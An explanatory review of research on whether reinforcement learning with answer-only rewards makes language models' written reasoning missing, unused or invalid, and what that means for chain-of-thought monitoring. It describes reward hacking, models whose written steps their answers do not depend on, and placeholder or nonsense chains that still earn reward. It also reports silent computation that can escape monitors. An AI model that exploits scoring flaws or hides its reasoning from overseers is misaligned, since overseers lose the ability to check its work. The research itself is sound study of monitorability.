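# Does reinforcement learning on simple tasks teach language models to skip reasoning steps?

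## What skipping a step means, and how the training works

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, often solve a problem by writing out intermediate steps before they answer. To compute 41 × 31, a model may write 41 × 30 = 1230 and 41 × 1 = 41, then add the two to get 1271. The text before the final answer is called the model's *chain of thought*. Developers improve these models with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and the training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. In mathematics, the program commonly checks only whether the final answer is correct, so a response can get full marks even if its steps are missing, wrong or irrelevant. Researchers disagree about whether this training makes such responses more likely.

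### Five responses that end in 1271

| Kind of response | What the model writes |
|---|---|
| Full working | 41 × 30 = 1230; 41 × 1 = 41; 1230 + 41 = 1271 |
| Bare answer | 1271 |
| Merged step | 41 × 31 = 1230 + 41 = 1271 |
| Unused reasoning | 41 × 30 = 1230; 41 × 1 = 41; 1230 + 41 = 1271 |
| Invalid step | 41 × 30 = 1240; 41 × 1 = 41; 1240 + 41 = 1271 |

The bare answer comes with no chain of thought at all, so a reader has nothing to check.

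A *merged step* is one written step that validly combines several smaller ones. For example, "41 × 31 = 1230 + 41" correctly carries out both multiplications at once. People who have done many such products write them this way. Simply counting lines would misclassify merged steps as skipped ones.

*Unused reasoning* means written steps that the model's answer does not depend on. In the table, its text is identical to the full working, so the only way to tell them apart is to delete or alter the steps. A model that relied on the steps would then change its answer at least some of the time, while a model that was going to answer 1271 anyway would still answer 1271.

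An *invalid step* is a written step that does not follow from what precedes it, even if the final answer is right. This chain gives 41 × 30 as 1240 instead of 1230, then 1240 + 41 as 1271 instead of 1281, so the second error cancels the first. The model probably did not get 1271 from the written sum, in which case the chain is unused as well as invalid. But a chain can have one fault without the other. A model that wrote 41 × 30 = 1220 and 41 × 1 = 51 could use those invalid steps to reach 1271 by adding the two wrong numbers correctly.

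*Shortcut reasoning* means reaching a correct answer with intermediate steps left out, unused or invalid. Merged steps do not count, though the line between a merged step and a missing one is not sharp. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, accept a chain as correct only if it is "logically accurate and complete", and a strict reader could call a merged step such as "1230 + 41" incomplete. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoid this problem by using an artificial task in which a model shortens strings of letters by fixed rules. If the rules turn "ae" into "c" and "bc" into "a", then going straight from "bae" to "a" is a valid merged step. A program can confirm this, but somebody has to judge whether a step in ordinary prose is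 merged or missing.

Missing text is different from missing computation. When a model writes only 1271, we know that the text is missing, but not whether the computation is. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example of the difference. The researchers taught a tiny two-layer transformer (the type of network behind nearly all leading language models) to multiply four-digit numbers. The first training examples contained written steps, in the style of 12 × 34 = 48 + 360 = 408. The researchers then removed the steps a few at a time until only the question and the answer remained. The finished model wrote only the product and got it right every time. The same kind of network, trained from the start on questions and answers without steps, got fewer than 1% right.

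When Bai and colleagues looked inside the successful model, they found the partial products. Its first layer combined pairs of digits and stored the results at earlier positions in the text, and its second layer retrieved them as the model wrote each digit of the answer. For 41 × 31, this means 1 × 1 = 1 for the units, 4 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 7 for the tens and 4 × 3 = 12 for the hundreds, which makes 1271. The model learned by imitating examples, without reinforcement learning, so the result shows only that a model can compute steps it does not write.

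Large models can also do a good deal of this. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was tested by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and, without writing any working, solved competition problems that would take a strong student an estimated 40 minutes. The limit for models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes. A two-digit product would take far less time than either.

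### How an outcome reward changes a model

An *outcome reward* depends only on the final answer, sometimes also on its format. A well-known example is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek. For the paper's first model, R1-Zero, one reward came from a program that checked the answer, and a second reward of equal weight went to responses that placed their reasoning between the required tags. Neither reward depended on the content of that reasoning. DeepSeek chose this design because it hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model could discover. It also avoided using a neural network as the grader, because models in large-scale training tend to find ways to fool one. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

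A *policy gradient* method turns such scores into changes in the model. For a question q and a response y that the model has just written, the plainest version of the update is:

change in θ ∝ (R − b) × ∇ log π(y | q)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. R is the reward, and b is a baseline, the expected reward. π(y | q) is the probability that the model writes y in reply to q, and the gradient ∇ of its logarithm gives the direction to move the parameters to make y more likely. The difference R − b, called the *advantage*, is how much better the response scored than expected. Training makes the response more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and the change is larger the further the advantage is from zero.

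In the formula, y is the whole response, both the chain of thought and the answer. A right answer therefore raises the probability of the steps before it, whether or not they helped.

Most of the experiments use one of two algorithms, which differ in where the baseline comes from. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced *PPO* and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. PPO gets its baseline from a value function, which is trained to predict the future reward from the text so far. For a language model, the value function is usually a second network of similar size. In the simplest variant, the advantage at each token (a word or piece of a word) is the final reward minus the prediction at that point. Suppose the prediction is 0.9 at the start of a response and falls to 0.4 after the false line 41 × 30 = 1240. If the response still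 ends in 1271 and earns a reward of 1, the first token gets an advantage of 0.1 and the token just after the error gets 0.6.

*GRPO* (Group Relative Policy Optimization) does not use the second network. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced it, the model writes a group of responses to the same question. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Under an outcome reward, every token in a response gets that response's advantage. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains the advantage as the value of a response relative to its peers on the same prompt. Both algorithms also limit each update. Once a token's probability has moved by more than a set fraction, say 20%, moving it further in the same direction no longer improves the training objective.

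If the five responses in the table are grouped with three that end in a wrong number, and each response scores 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average score is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.484. Each wrong response then gets an advantage of about −1.29, and each right one gets about +0.77. The full working, the bare answer, and the response with the false line 41 × 30 = 1240 all get the same positive advantage.

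So the rewards in this one group don't favour sound working over a shortcut. If training comes to favour one of them, the cause must lie elsewhere. One kind of response may be right more often over thousands of questions, the starting model may write one kind more often, or the cause may be a feature of the algorithm, such as how it treats length. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues, 2025) analyses the treatment of length in both PPO and GRPO.

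DeepSeekMath also tried rewarding each step separately. This requires a grader that can judge steps, which is much harder than comparing a number with an answer key.

### Which tasks count as simple

If all eight responses had ended in 1271, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the rewards. The same is true if all eight are wrong. Training needs a mixture of right and wrong answers, and Fatemi and colleagues point out that a model can learn from final answers alone only if it at least occasionally gets them right.

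A task is simple if a program can check the answer, the solution takes only a few steps, and the *starting model* (the model before reinforcement learning) already succeeds often. Examples include two-digit multiplication, short equations and many small puzzles. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) chose tasks partly by how often their starting model, a small open one with 3 billion parameters, succeeded. They took 40 puzzle types from a public collection of over 100, preferring those the model sometimes but not always solved. They dropped one type because the model already got 80% of it right.

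Simple tasks are also the ones where a model has least need to write anything down. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, distinguish the *necessity* to think out loud from the *propensity* to do so. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and information moves only upwards through them while the model produces a token. A long enough series of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the written text, which is the only way to carry a late result back to an early layer. Multiplying 41 by 31 takes far fewer steps than a large model's layers allow, so a model that writes out the working does so from propensity, which training can change quite easily. Simple tasks are therefore a good place to look for skipping, but a model that stops showing its work on two-digit products may still have to show it on a hard proof.

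### The question, and why anyone reads the steps

The question is whether reinforcement learning with an outcome reward, on simple tasks, raises the share of a model's correct answers in which intermediate steps are missing, unused or invalid, compared with the starting model. Wen and colleagues observe that even before such training, models often write inaccurate or incomplete chains of reasoning that happen to reach the right answer, so shortcuts in a trained model do not by themselves show that the training caused them. Shorter chains are not enough evidence either, since merging steps also shortens them.

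People read the steps mainly to check answers. Someone who sees 41 × 30 = 1230, for example, can confirm that line before reading the next. Yu and colleagues distinguish two properties that such a reader needs: the model's answer should depend on the chain, and the chain should be explicit enough to lead an outside reader to the same answer. Unused reasoning, which the model writes but doesn't rely on, can have the second property without the first. It is arguably the worst kind of shortcut for a reader, because it is harder to notice than a missing step.

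The other use is watching for bad behaviour. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines an AI system's monitorability as the degree to which overseers can tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Developers now run models as agents that carry out long tasks on their own, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that one AI system typically reviews both the actions of another and the reasoning text in which that system plans them. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues looked for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the job. They found that a monitor that read the chain of thought could be far more effective at catching it than one that saw only actions and outputs.

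Korbak and colleagues argue that under a pure outcome reward, the chain is under pressure only to help reach a correct answer. The model isn't rewarded for making its reasoning look harmless, so signs of an intention to misbehave may well appear in the chain. But the model isn't directly rewarded for writing the steps down either. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) points out that a chain with no information beyond the prompt cannot help anyone monitor an agent, so if the steps disappear, the chain is no longer useful for monitoring.

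Language models are becoming better at doing without written steps. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this to better text prediction in pretraining, the first stage of training, and to some changes in network design. It links reinforcement learning to a different ability, controlling what appears in the chain. There are three views on a separate question, whether training on final answers leads models to use their growing capacity for silent computation and so stop relying on what they write.

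Yu and colleagues' results support the view that rewarding only answers lets written reasoning fall out of use. Wen and colleagues argue that rewarding correct answers strengthens sound reasoning, because sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning. Abdulsalam and colleagues' experiments support the view that training merges small steps into larger valid ones, so a chain of reasoning can have fewer lines and still be correct.

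## The view that rewarding only answers lets written reasoning fall out of use

When only the answer is rewarded, a reasoning step can affect the score only by changing the chance that the answer is right. Holders of this view conclude that training preserves steps that raise that chance, but that nothing prevents other steps from becoming vague, false or irrelevant. Korbak and colleagues compare the chain of thought under such training to a network's internal activations, which nobody supervises directly either. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) go further in *Position*, writing that this kind of training makes correct answers more likely "with no guarantees of trace correctness" and objecting to calling the text before the answer reasoning at all.

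A small calculation makes the argument more precise and also exposes a gap in it. Suppose a model writes a certain step in a share w of its responses to a question. It answers correctly with probability a when it writes the step and with probability c when it doesn't. The expected reward is then wa + (1 − w)c, and responses that contain the step have an average advantage of

a − [wa + (1 − w)c] = (1 − w)(a − c)

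Consider a model that writes a reasoning step in 80% of its responses and is right 95% of the time with the step and 55% without it. The average advantage is +0.08 for responses with the step and −0.32 for responses without it, so training makes the step more common. If the model is right 95% of the time either way, both averages are zero.

A step with zero advantage is neither reinforced nor penalised, so a useless step disappears only because of something other than the reward, such as chance variation in a finite number of samples or the way the algorithm treats length. The reward itself removes a step only if the model answers correctly less often with the step than without it, for example because it makes slips when it writes out the working.

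A model may also fail to learn a useful step. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) treats reasoning as a series of choices about which sub-task to do next, and derives the expected training signal at each choice when only the final outcome earns a reward. It proves that a poor starting model can fail to learn even very simple combinations of sub-tasks through this training.

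### Two measures of a chain of thought

Yu and colleagues put the view to an experimental test, using two measures that they devised for it.

*Causal Importance of Reasoning* is a *truncation test*: it cuts the chain of thought short and checks whether the model's answer changes. The model first writes a complete chain of T tokens and an answer. The researchers then keep only the first k tokens, force the model to answer at once, and record p(k), the probability it now gives to its original answer. They repeat this for every k and compare each result with p(T), the probability after the full chain:

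causal importance = the average of JS(p(k), p(T)) over k = 1, …, T

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions. Here each distribution has only two outcomes, the original answer and anything else, so the divergence takes a simple form:

JS(p, r) = H((p + r)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(r), where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

It is zero when p and r are equal. Its maximum is 1 with logarithms to base 2 and about 0.69 with natural logarithms. Yu and colleagues don't state which base they use.

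The product 41 × 31 can serve as an example, with invented probabilities and with cuts only at the ends of the steps:

| Part of the chain kept | Probability of 1271, model that uses its steps | Probability of 1271, model that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 41 × 30 = 1230 | 0.20 | 0.93 |
| 41 × 30 = 1230; 41 × 1 = 41 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| 41 × 30 = 1230; 41 × 1 = 41; 1230 + 41 = 1271 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

For the model that uses its steps, the three divergences (using base-2 logarithms) are 0.48, 0.14 and 0, so its causal importance is about 0.21. The other model's causal importance is below 0.001. A chain the model uses can score well below the maximum because the average includes late cuts, made after the answer is settled. A score of 0.1 would mean roughly that the answer went from very unlikely to nearly certain a tenth of the way through the chain.

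*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) independently introduced a similar measure to detect reward hacking. The measure is the area under a curve of expected reward against the percentage of the chain kept. A model that exploits a loophole can get the reward after very little of its chain. Neither measure can show whether a model that answers early has guessed or carried out the steps silently.

*Sufficiency of Reasoning* concerns the reader of the chain. The researchers delete the final answer wherever it appears in the chain and give the rest to a second model, the verifier, with instructions to follow the reasoning exactly. The verifier does this twice, once with the original question and once without:

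sufficiency = 1 if the verifier gives the same answer both times, and 0 otherwise

For example, a chain might contain the full working for 41 × 31 with the answer, 1271, deleted. The verifier can finish the sum 1230 + 41 with or without the question, so the chain scores 1. If the chain had been "I will split the second number and add the partial products", the verifier could perhaps still compute 1271 with the question, but without it there would be no numbers to multiply, and the chain would score 0. The verifier was OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. When Yu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini instead, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.97.

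Yu and colleagues call sufficiency a permissive measure because a chain can pass without including every step. A chain that validly merges steps therefore need not score lower. A chain with errors can also pass. If it contained the false line 41 × 30 = 1240, a verifier that follows the chain would reach 1281 both times, and the chain would still score 1. So low causal importance suggests unused reasoning, and low sufficiency suggests missing or vague steps, but neither measure detects invalid steps. Both measures also apply to right and wrong answers, whereas shortcut reasoning concerns only right ones.

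### Forty puzzles before and after training

The puzzles came from ReasoningGym, where a program grades each answer from 0 to 1. The main experiments started with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B, which had been trained to follow instructions but not specifically to reason before answering. For each of the 40 tasks, Yu and colleagues trained it with GRPO on 20,000 examples. The model wrote eight responses to each question, each with up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning.

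Of the 40 tasks, causal importance fell on 19 and ended below 0.1 on 18. Sufficiency fell on 17. These counts support the claim in the paper's title that outcome rewards do not guarantee reasoning of either kind, but they don't show a general decline, because each measure rose or stayed level on slightly more than half the tasks. A low final score also doesn't always mean a fall, since tasks that started low on both measures rarely improved.

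The tasks where causal importance rose include Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. It probably rose there because finding the right combination takes trial and error, which a small model can't easily do without writing. On a geometry task, the trained model also wrote out real intermediate results, such as the slopes of lines and the point where they cross.

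On the task manipulate_matrix, by contrast, Yu and colleagues found that accuracy could improve while the chains shrank to bare plans. The task gives the model a small grid of numbers and a list of operations, such as mirroring the grid or deleting a row. One chain from a model rewarded only for answers repeats the list in words ("removing the 3rd column and replacing all 8s with 6s") but never writes down the resulting grid, so it contains no work for a reader to check.

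On futoshiki, a number puzzle similar to sudoku, the trained Qwen model wrote only that the player needs to solve the puzzle to find the correct numbers. Meta's Llama 3.2-3B, one of three other models in the appendix, ended up writing "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from its instructions.

The trained model still wrote out its steps for the most ordinary arithmetic problem among the printed examples. Asked to solve 91a + 101 = 2103, it subtracted 101 to get 2002, divided by 91 and answered 22. But a model may not use the steps it writes, and Yu and colleagues describe the reasoning chains in this set of examples overall as uninformative and unfaithful. The set comes from a check on five tasks in which they replaced GRPO with a modified version, Dr. GRPO, and got very similar chains.

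A task's score before training partly predicted its score afterwards. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings and runs from −1 to 1, was 0.40 for causal importance and 0.62 for sufficiency. This makes sense because training has little to reinforce if hardly any of the early chains contain usable steps.

Both measures reliably increased on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points, but sufficiency fell on 63% of the tasks with smaller gains. Across all tasks, gains in accuracy had a correlation of 0.57 with gains in sufficiency, but only 0.17 with gains in causal importance, which is not statistically significant. When the model learned a task well, its chains tended to become clearer to a reader, but the model did not reliably use them more.

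The same training on the hardest level of MATH, a collection of competition problems, produced large gains in accuracy (from 0.11 to 0.56), causal importance (from 0.23 to 0.51), and sufficiency (from 0.23 to 0.42). The 45-point gain in accuracy is slightly below the 50-point line, so that line is better treated as a rough guide than a threshold.

Yu and colleagues give one of the trained model's MATH chains as an example of longer, clearer reasoning. The problem asks for the area of the region where y is at least |x| and at most 3 − |x|. This region is a square with corners at (0, 0), (1.5, 1.5), (0, 3) and (−1.5, 1.5), so its area is 4.5. The chain instead describes a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), two of which lie outside the region. The triangle's area is ½ × 6 × 1.5, which also happens to be 4.5. The chain is detailed and easy to follow, and its answer would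 earn the full reward, but its reasoning is invalid. One example can't show how common such chains are, but it does show that both measures can rise even when steps are invalid.

### Training the same model to answer directly

Low causal importance suggests that a model did not need its written reasoning. Yu and colleagues tested this by training a second set of models on the same tasks with the same settings, but instructing them to answer immediately, without reasoning first.

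They then looked at the tasks on which the reasoning model had finished below 0.15 on both measures, and report an average difference in final accuracy of −0.053. They don't specify there which model they subtracted from which, but according to the caption of the accompanying plot, points below zero are tasks where training without reasoning did better. The models that answered directly were therefore ahead by about 5 percentage points. On tasks where the reasoning model finished with a high score on at least one measure, reasoning was ahead by 18 points.

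This comparison is good evidence for the view because it relies on accuracy as well as the two measures. It suggests that a − c in the earlier calculation was close to zero or slightly negative on the low-scoring tasks, and therefore that the reward didn't favor writing useful steps. The calculation doesn't match the experiment exactly, since a and c describe one model's responses with and without a step, while the experiment compares two models with different training. But the comparison still suggests that the written chains improved these models' accuracy little or not at all.

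### Worked examples before the reinforcement learning

Another of Yu and colleagues' experiments suggests that these tasks do call for written reasoning. They chose eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero, among them manipulate_matrix, futoshiki, a small sudoku and counting the 1s in a binary number. A stronger model, OpenAI's o3-mini, wrote step-by-step solutions as if for a student. Before the reinforcement learning began, the researchers trained the small model to imitate between 2 and 512 of these solutions. They left out the final answers to teach a way of reasoning rather than the answers. The reinforcement learning then used the ordinary outcome reward.

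| Worked examples | Causal importance at the end | Sufficiency at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | about 0.18 to 0.28 | about 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Without examples, causal importance fell from about 0.1 and sufficiency from about 0.2 during training. With examples, both measures kept rising during reinforcement learning, although the reward was the same. Accuracy levelled off at about 0.3 without examples and reached roughly 0.5 to 0.63 with the larger sets of examples.

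So good written steps did help on these tasks, but the 3-billion-parameter model had not learned to write them by itself. The models that answered directly had matched a model that reasoned badly, which doesn't show that reasoning was useless. The view can therefore claim that an outcome reward will leave reasoning unused if the model's own steps don't raise its accuracy, even on tasks where better steps would. Once the model can write such steps, the same reward appears to maintain and strengthen them. The proof that training can fail from a poor starting model describes a similar problem, though in an idealised setting.

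It took only two or eight example solutions, which can't teach a model much about sudoku but can show it that a solution should contain the intermediate grids. Part of what the model lacked was therefore probably the habit of writing intermediate results, and not only the ability to compute them.

### Rewarding the reasoning directly

If the trouble is that the reward ignores the chain, one remedy is to add a term for it. Yu and colleagues tried two such rewards:

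reward = outcome + α × sufficiency

reward = outcome + β × causal importance

They computed causal importance at only ten cuts per chain to save time. With α or β set to 1, each added reward raised the measure it targeted and generally the other too. Final accuracy stayed about the same as with the outcome reward alone. Neither added reward improved accuracy on tasks where the starting model almost never succeeded, since it carries no information about the right answer.

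A model could earn the sufficiency reward by copying the question into its chain, because the verifier would then see the question both times. The researchers checked for this by rescoring the chains with a stricter version of the measure that also removes paraphrases of the question, and the improvement remained.

But some of the chains they write are nonsense, with explicit steps that don't support the conclusion. One task asks for the smallest number of swaps that would make a string of 0s and 1s alternate. A model trained with the causal-importance reward writes two long lists of numbers with no visible connection to the string, then answers 557. This chain might well score high on causal importance, because no one could predict 557 before reading it and the measure, unlike sufficiency, doesn't remove the answer from the chain. A model trained with the sufficiency reward works through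 the same kind of puzzle in more sensible-looking steps, finds that two patterns need 10 swaps each, and concludes that the minimum is −1 "because both scenarios require the same number of swaps".

Others have had less success with such rewards. *Why2Speak* (2026) added a reward for dependence on the written reasoning and found no measurable improvement over a reward for accuracy alone. It suggests as one explanation that a model can earn this reward by depending on the presence of *some* text in the reasoning section, whatever the text contains. It also found that repeating one training run with different random seeds changed the results more than switching between rewards did. Yu and colleagues report repeated runs only for the causal-importance reward, so small differences between their other conditions may be noise. In models that take both images and text, *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought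 Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) found that rewarding faithfulness helped keep answers consistent with the reasoning, but the reward also favoured easy strategies, such as following a correct caption supplied with the image.

### Larger models and other tests

Yu and colleagues' models had between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and each learned a single type of puzzle. The researchers also preferred tasks that the 3-billion-parameter model already solved some of the time. This may overrepresent tasks that a model can partly solve without writing, which are where the view predicts written reasoning will fall out of use. The count of 19 falls in 40 therefore can't be generalized to all reasoning tasks.

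In the appendix, the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, ended training with low sufficiency and low causal importance on most tasks. For the 7-billion-parameter model, sufficiency generally rose during training, but causal importance still ended near zero on some tasks. If that pattern continued, larger models would write clear reasoning chains that their answers don't always depend on.

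*Of Chains and Gains* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in a very different task, judging the quality of photographs. Its models look at an image, write their reasoning and give a score, and the reward depends only on how well the scores agree with human ratings. To test whether the scores depended on the written reasoning, the researchers replaced each chain of reasoning with one that the same model had written about another image. For a model with 7 billion parameters and no reinforcement learning on this task, the swap lowered the correlation between its scores and the human ratings from 0.60 to 0.05. After reinforcement learning, the swap lowered the correlation only from 0.89 to 0.81 under one reward and from 0.93 to 0.92 under another. Yet the chains had become more informative, because when the untrained model scored images using the trained models' chains, its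 correlation rose from 0.60 to between 0.86 and 0.88.

At 32 billion parameters, training reduced dependence on the chain much less. The swap lowered the correlation by 0.61 before training and by 0.43 after. In another control, replacing the chain with meaningless filler did not hurt the untrained 7-billion-parameter model, whose correlation rose by 0.05. That model had not needed its chain even before training, but a chain about the wrong image could mislead it. Training mostly made it harder for a false chain to pull the score away from what the model saw in the image. Many users would count this as an improvement, even though it means the model depends less on the text.

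In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) inserted plausible but flawed reasoning into the chains of thought of 12 open models, the largest with 120 billion parameters. They counted an output as faithful if the insertion had some effect and the reasoning and answer stayed consistent. By this standard, 49.7% of outputs failed, mostly for inconsistency, and failures were concentrated in areas such as mathematics and code. Comparisons within model families suggested that adding reinforcement learning after supervised training can lower faithfulness even when accuracy does not fall.

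Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, studied two small models that could already write long chains of reasoning. They scored how well a monitor could tell from the chain whether a hint in the question had influenced the answer. Training on mathematics raised this score by 0.11 in the first 300 steps and then lowered it by 0.04. The rise coincided with more attention to the question and, in most cases, less attention from the answer to the chain, which would fit the view that chains can become more readable without being used more. But attention is only weak evidence of use, and in one of the two models, versions that were easier to monitor also tended to change their answers more readily when the researchers altered the chain's conclusion.

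Some results suggest the opposite. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) estimated how often individual reasoning steps are necessary for a model's answer. On mathematics, the estimates were 9% for OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.4 and 88% for its reasoning model o4-mini, and 4% for DeepSeek's V3.2 and 91% for its R1-32B. Models from xAI and Google didn't fit this pattern. Comparing separate models also can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek's released 32B version of R1 had learned by imitating the full R1's outputs.

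*Correlation or Causation* (2025) is harder to dismiss because it also looked at how a model changed during training. It found that reinforcement learning on verified answers reduced spurious correlations in the reasoning and steadily strengthened the causal links, while models trained to imitate other models' outputs kept their deficiencies.

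## The view that rewarding correct answers strengthens sound reasoning

A model that makes a mistake in its reasoning usually gets the answer wrong. A chain of thought is *sound* here if it has no missing or invalid steps. If sound chains of thought lead to correct answers more often than unsound ones, rewarding correct answers also indirectly rewards sound reasoning. Wen and colleagues formalize this idea as a theorem about GRPO.

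The theorem's main assumption is that a model is more likely to answer correctly after a sound chain of reasoning than after an unsound one. Wen and colleagues call this "logical coherence" and attribute it to pretraining, in which the model learns from text which conclusions usually follow from which steps. They also assume that the model writes many responses to each question, some right and some wrong, so that the group's average score is a reliable baseline. On average, sound chains then score above this baseline and unsound ones below it, so training makes sound chains more common even though the grader doesn't check the reasoning.

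The same algebra applies to any feature of a response that correlates with correct answers. Wen and colleagues use it to explain why R1-Zero's responses grew longer during training. Whether rewarding correct answers strengthens sound reasoning therefore depends on how closely sound reasoning correlates with correct answers.

### How strong the push is

Let s be the share of responses that are sound, a the chance of a right answer after sound steps, and b the chance after unsound or missing steps. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is μ = sa + (1 − s)b and the standard deviation is √(μ(1 − μ)). The average advantage of a sound response is then

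(a − μ) / √(μ(1 − μ)) = (1 − s)(a − b) / √(μ(1 − μ))

This calculation extends the earlier one from a single step to whole chains and divides by the standard deviation, as GRPO does. The figures below are invented for illustration and assume that half the responses are sound.

| | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Right after sound steps (a) | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Right after unsound or missing steps (b) | 0.97 | 0.05 |
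| Average reward | 0.98 | 0.475 |
| Advantage of a sound response | about +0.07 | about +0.85 |
| Share of right answers that come from unsound responses | 49% | 5% |
| Groups of eight in which every answer is right | 85% | under 1% |

The push towards sound reasoning is about twelve times as strong on the hard task as on the easy one. On the easy task, most groups contain eight right answers, and the model learns nothing from them. Nearly half of the rewarded responses are also unsound. The argument is therefore strong for hard tasks but weak for easy ones. The push on easy tasks is still positive, so the argument doesn't imply that reasoning will get worse there, but a fairly small pressure in the other direction, such as a reward for brevity, could outweigh it.

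### A score that also checks the chain

Researchers often report Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K responses to a question is right. Models trained on final answers beat their starting models when K is small, but the starting models often catch up or overtake them when K is large. Some researchers conclude that the training only helps a model find solutions it could already reach. Wen and colleagues devised a new measure to explain this result and test their own view, which is that the starting model reaches many of its right answers at large K through bad reasoning. Luck can matter when K is large. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times would hit the right one about 64% of the time.

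Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts a response as a success only if both the answer and the chain are correct. If a model writes G responses and n of them succeed, the estimate for either measure is

1 − (ways to choose K responses from the G − n failures) / (ways to choose K from all G)

In the group of eight responses to 41 × 31 described earlier, five answers are correct, so Pass@2 is 1 − 3/28, or 0.89. If a judge rejected the bare answer and the response with an invalid step, three successes would remain, and CoT-Pass@2 would be 1 − 10/28, or 0.64. One of those three contains reasoning that the model did not use to reach its answer, so CoT-Pass@K can detect missing and invalid steps but not unused ones.

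Wen and colleagues compared Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained using a GRPO-based method. An 8-billion-parameter relative of DeepSeek-R1 judged each chain of thought three times. On AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K for every K up to 1,024, even though the starting model caught up on Pass@K. The gap was largest on AIME 2025, whose problems appeared too late to be in the starting model's training data.

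In one example of what the judge filtered out, the starting model was solving a problem about a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola. It concluded that this rhombus was a square because a rhombus's diagonals cross at right angles and cut each other in half. That doesn't follow, but the rest of the working leads to the right answer, 480.

The advantage was much less apparent on two easier problem sets, Math-500 and AMC23, where the starting model could already find correct solutions within a few tries. The a-and-b calculation would predict this, though Wen and colleagues point out that the starting model may also have memorized some of these problems. Training brought no improvement on Minerva, a set with many physics questions.

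They also repeated the training themselves and tracked the share of correct answers that had sound reasoning. This share, which is close to the quantity that matters for skipping, rose steadily from the first steps. But on the easier training questions, which the starting model had solved at least once in 64 tries, accuracy approached 100% after about 180 steps while a substantial fraction of responses still contained flawed reasoning. Once nearly every answer is right, few groups of responses contain the mixture of scores that GRPO needs, so the training signal favouring sound reasoning weakens before the flaws are gone. Even these easier questions were competition-style problems, far harder than two-digit multiplication.

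### Whether the judge can tell

All of these results depend on a language model's ability to recognise a bad chain of reasoning. Wen and colleagues checked some of the model's verdicts by hand on difficult problems. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) tested the judge more systematically. They took 720 correct solutions to mathematics problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese, damaged them in controlled ways, and recorded how often three judges, including the one Wen and colleagues had used, still accepted them.

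| Change to the solution | Accepted by V4-Flash | Accepted by Qwen3.6 | Accepted by Wen and colleagues' judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number in the middle altered | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Last quarter of the chain deleted | about 85% | about 92% | about 87% |
| Only the final answer altered | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| The same wrong answer put in throughout | 25% | 54% | 62% |

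Altering a number in the working had no measurable effect on any judge. The two larger judges mostly checked whether the chain agreed with the answer, so they were more lenient when the wrong answer appeared throughout. Wen and colleagues' judge also accepted most wrong answers.

This weakens the AIME result but doesn't overturn it. In the same audit, one of the larger judges approved only 62% of right answers from Qwen2.5 models, compared with 95% from newer models. Wen and colleagues studied the Qwen2.5 family, and their own judge gave a similar overall result for it. So the judges do react to something in the older models' chains. A judge could easily miss one changed number in a long solution and still detect that a rhombus has become a square. Taşaltı and colleagues also didn't check by hand whether each altered number mattered to later steps. But nobody knows how much of the AIME gap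 comes from better reasoning rather than from chains that merely look more complete.

CoT-Pass@64 adds little to Pass@64 for newer models. The average gap between the two was 19.7 percentage points for the Qwen2.5 models and 4.1 for Qwen3.5 and Google's Gemma 4.

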